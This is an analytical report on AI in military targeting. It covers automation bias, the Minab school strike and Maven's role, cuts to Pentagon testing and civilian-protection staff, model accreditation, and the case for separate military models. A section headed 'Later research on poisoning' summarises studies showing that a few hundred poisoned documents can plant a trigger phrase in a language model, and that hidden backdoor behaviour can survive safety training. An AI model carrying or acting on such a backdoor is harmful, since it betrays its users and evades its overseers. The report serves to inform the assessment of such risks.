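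Experienced reviewers catch more errors than beginners, but they still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested diagnosis category that was sometimes deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, all groups chose the right category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent. If software mislabeled 50 sites in a list of 1,000, reviewers who performed like the most experienced radiologists would miss 27 of the errors, and those who performed like the least experienced would miss 40.

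A short course on AI may even make people more likely to rely on it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with and without advice. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly suspicious of it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew a lot. A military that gives 100,000 people accounts and an afternoon of instruction may be producing many users who know just enough to over-rely on AI.

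People and software do sometimes work well together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But teams tended to gain when the people were better than the software. Soldiers were better than Maven in 2024, so a soldier with time to look could plausibly have done better with it than without it.

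People often have too little time to check targets. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) cites reports that some Israeli soldiers in Gaza had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told MyJoyOnline that prioritising speed and scale leaves very little time to check for civilians. Former US officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems used in the war mostly worked as designed, but that the people may not have been able to keep up.

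### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. KEYT reports that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

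Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. US Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, according to Airwars (2026). The Pentagon had not published its report by late October.

The available information about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation from September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) retells it, but the headline goes well beyond the findings. For years, US databases had listed the site as part of a military compound. Builders appear to have finished walling the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings.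 An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

Bloomberg's sources said Maven then included the site in its recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

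The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said instead that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts can be true if the warnings appeared in another program, or if they only noted that a file was old. The remedy depends on whether the software needed a better check or already had one that people clicked past.

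Sources disagree about how much AI was to blame. An early internal finding attributed the mistake to human error rather than the technology, but Völkerrechtsblog objects that the two are hard to separate when software shapes how people process intelligence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise argues that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence but can amplify existing failures. According to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran, so the fact that it handled this target is weak evidence by itself that AI was at fault.

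There is even less evidence that a language model was at fault. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target.

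AI's role has not been established. The incorrect record predated the war, and people had handled it for years without correcting it. It is unclear whether staff would have looked at a recent picture of the site if they had had hours instead of minutes.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault. The company has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

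Checking whether listed sites are still military is probably a better job for a general model than finding targets, because false alarms do much less harm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 listed sites are no longer military, and a model that compares each label with a recent image catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag about 59 sites in total. At 20 minutes each, ten analysts could recheck them all in about two hours. The check fails if the analysts assume that the other 941 sites are all still military.

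### Fewer people to check

Before the war began, the Pentagon was shrinking the offices that look for such mistakes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its operational testing office, which judges whether equipment works under realistic conditions, to cut its staff from 94 people to 46. The order affected far more than AI, but it left fewer independent testers while the number of models was growing.

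The Pentagon cut civilian protection more deeply. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme from 2022 that called for more thorough planning before an attack, including live maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Civilian protection staff across the Pentagon fell by about 90 percent to fewer than 20 people, Bloomberg found, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one, as *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) also reports. No specialist from these teams reviewed the Minab site.

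Ten people could not have studied 1,000 targets in a day either. At ten minutes per target, each would have needed almost 17 hours without a break. But they could have started on the fixed sites weeks earlier, and the job of such a team is to find places like a school with a playground beside a naval base.

### Accreditation and analytic standards

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has a pilot programme, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, to judge every model by one standard framework. This is meant to help users distinguish tested models from those that have only performed well in a demonstration. The agency's 2024 public announcement gave no pass marks.

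General models are harder to accredit. Testers could check each of the 38 classes in Maven's first detector, but a vision-language model accepts any question an analyst can type, so there is no complete list to test. Accreditation should therefore cover a model for a particular task and setting, such as counting ships in clear optical images of harbours. An analyst who uses the same model to look for launchers in snow would be outside the approval, and the software should display that.

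US intelligence agencies already have rules that could cover the models' output. Intelligence Community Directive 203, their standard for written analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. It also defines terms for probability, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent. Confidence is separate from probability and depends on the quality of the evidence.

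A detector is a source, so its credibility depends partly on its error rates in that terrain. In the earlier example of a search for launchers, only 15 percent of alerts were right, so an alert without other evidence would justify saying that a launcher is "very unlikely" to be there. Few readers of an alert would guess that, and NGA's label "machine-generated GEOINT" identifies the product as made by software but doesn't give the error rate for such products.

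Language models can use words such as "likely" without meeting the standard for using them. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the models of the time were usually overconfident when asked to state their certainty as a number. Newer models may be better. An agency can check a model by collecting a few hundred of its "likely" judgments and counting how many came true.

### The argument for separate military models

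In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues argue that better testing would not be enough. Their case has four premises.

1. Developers train commercial models on enormous amounts of web data and on the work of many unknown labellers. Nobody can trace all of it.
2. The data includes personal information, which can help someone to identify or track people. No reliable method removes it from a finished model, and attackers can extract some of it just by asking questions.
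3. The same openness creates new routes of attack. An adversary can plant bad examples in the training data or craft inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, and fine-tuning doesn't dependably fix either problem.
4. Military and other safety-critical systems require traceability, meaning a record of every component and where it came from.

They conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military systems and personal data from commercial foundation models.

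The fourth premise is sound, at least for targeting. The US Navy's chief information officer has said commercial models are "not recommended for operational use cases", as Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* reports.

The second claim is true but proves less than it seems to. The main example is Israel's Lavender, which helped compile lists of people to attack in Gaza and had an error rate near 10 percent, according to +972 Magazine. Defense One describes Lavender as a foundation model, but Khlaaf and colleagues explicitly say it is not. Khlaaf's co-author Meredith Whittaker told Defense One that Ukraine can't build such a system because it lacks detailed surveillance data on Russia's population. That suggests the dangerous personal data sits mostly in the databases an army connects to its software, so removing it from a model's training data would not have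 stopped Lavender.

Extraction is also a smaller threat on a classified network, where an adversary can't normally query the model. The risk remains for the public version of the same model, and it would be serious if a developer trained that version on military data.

#### Later research on poisoning

The third premise has held up best. Data poisoning means slipping chosen examples into the training data so that the model misbehaves later, often only when a certain phrase appears. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested this on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model of any size tested, though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share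 of the data, which would make large models safer.

The effect they planted was harmless, since the models only produced gibberish. The experiment doesn't show that the same number of documents could make a far larger model misreport launchers, or that the effect would survive a developer's later training. But in earlier work, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave models hidden bad behaviour and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it.

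An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss such a flaw, because the test reports are unlikely to contain the trigger. Comparing answers from two developers' models would help, unless both models were trained on the same poisoned pages.

But an adversary could more easily publish a false report and wait for the software to retrieve it. A separate military model would process the same false report. Khlaaf and colleagues themselves warn about models that write targeting reports from open sources full of disinformation.

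#### Weaker and later

An obvious objection to building a separate model is that it would be worse and arrive years later. This objection is hard to rebut for language models. The Army documents used to train TRACLM would hardly be enough to teach a model to write, and Unit 8200, which had far more text, still had no model in confirmed use after two years.

For radar, by contrast, a small network trained on radar images did far better before fine-tuning than an enormous model trained on photographs. A military force that wants training data it can trace could build its own radar model and lose little performance.

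Khlaaf and colleagues concede that military-only models would still be inaccurate and could still leak data, and they ask governments to assess whether such models are feasible, so their argument is best read as a demand for proof before use. Fully separating military models from commercial ones makes sense for narrow detectors used close to a strike, but for summarising patrol reports it would take years and leave most of the errors in place.

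### How long testing takes

The time depends mainly on how many examples the testers need. If a model's recall is *r* and they want to know it to within *d* either way with 95 percent confidence, they need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{d^2}$$

real objects. For a recall of 90 percent, give or take 5 points, that is 138 launchers. They need another 138 for each condition that might change the answer, such as snow, so four conditions take more than 550. They also need the tens of thousands of empty images that it takes to measure a very low false-alarm rate.

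Text is quicker to test. If 300 randomly chosen summaries contain no serious fabrications, the true rate is very probably below 1 percent. Checking each one against its sources might take 15 minutes, or 75 hours for the whole set.

These are rough estimates for a unit with a handful of analysts to spare.

| Test | Time |
|---|---|
| 300 summaries, checked against their sources | 1 to 2 weeks |
| New image model on a test set the unit already has | A few days to 2 weeks |
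| Trial with users, including planted errors | 3 to 6 weeks |
| Image model in a new theatre, with new labels | 2 to 4 months |
| The same through all seasons, without archived images | Up to a year |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 126 days after GPT-5.4, and GPT-6 Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6, not counting the versions in between. A unit can test a summarising tool and watch people use it within either gap. It can barely fit the work in the first two rows of the table and a short user trial into the Pentagon's 30-day target, and only if security approval takes no time.

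Testing a model for the first time in a new theatre may take longer than the model stays current. The unit then has to skip releases or use models it has not properly tested. A unit that gets a model in April and has no winter images can't measure how well the model works in snow until about December, by which time the developer will probably have replaced it at least twice.
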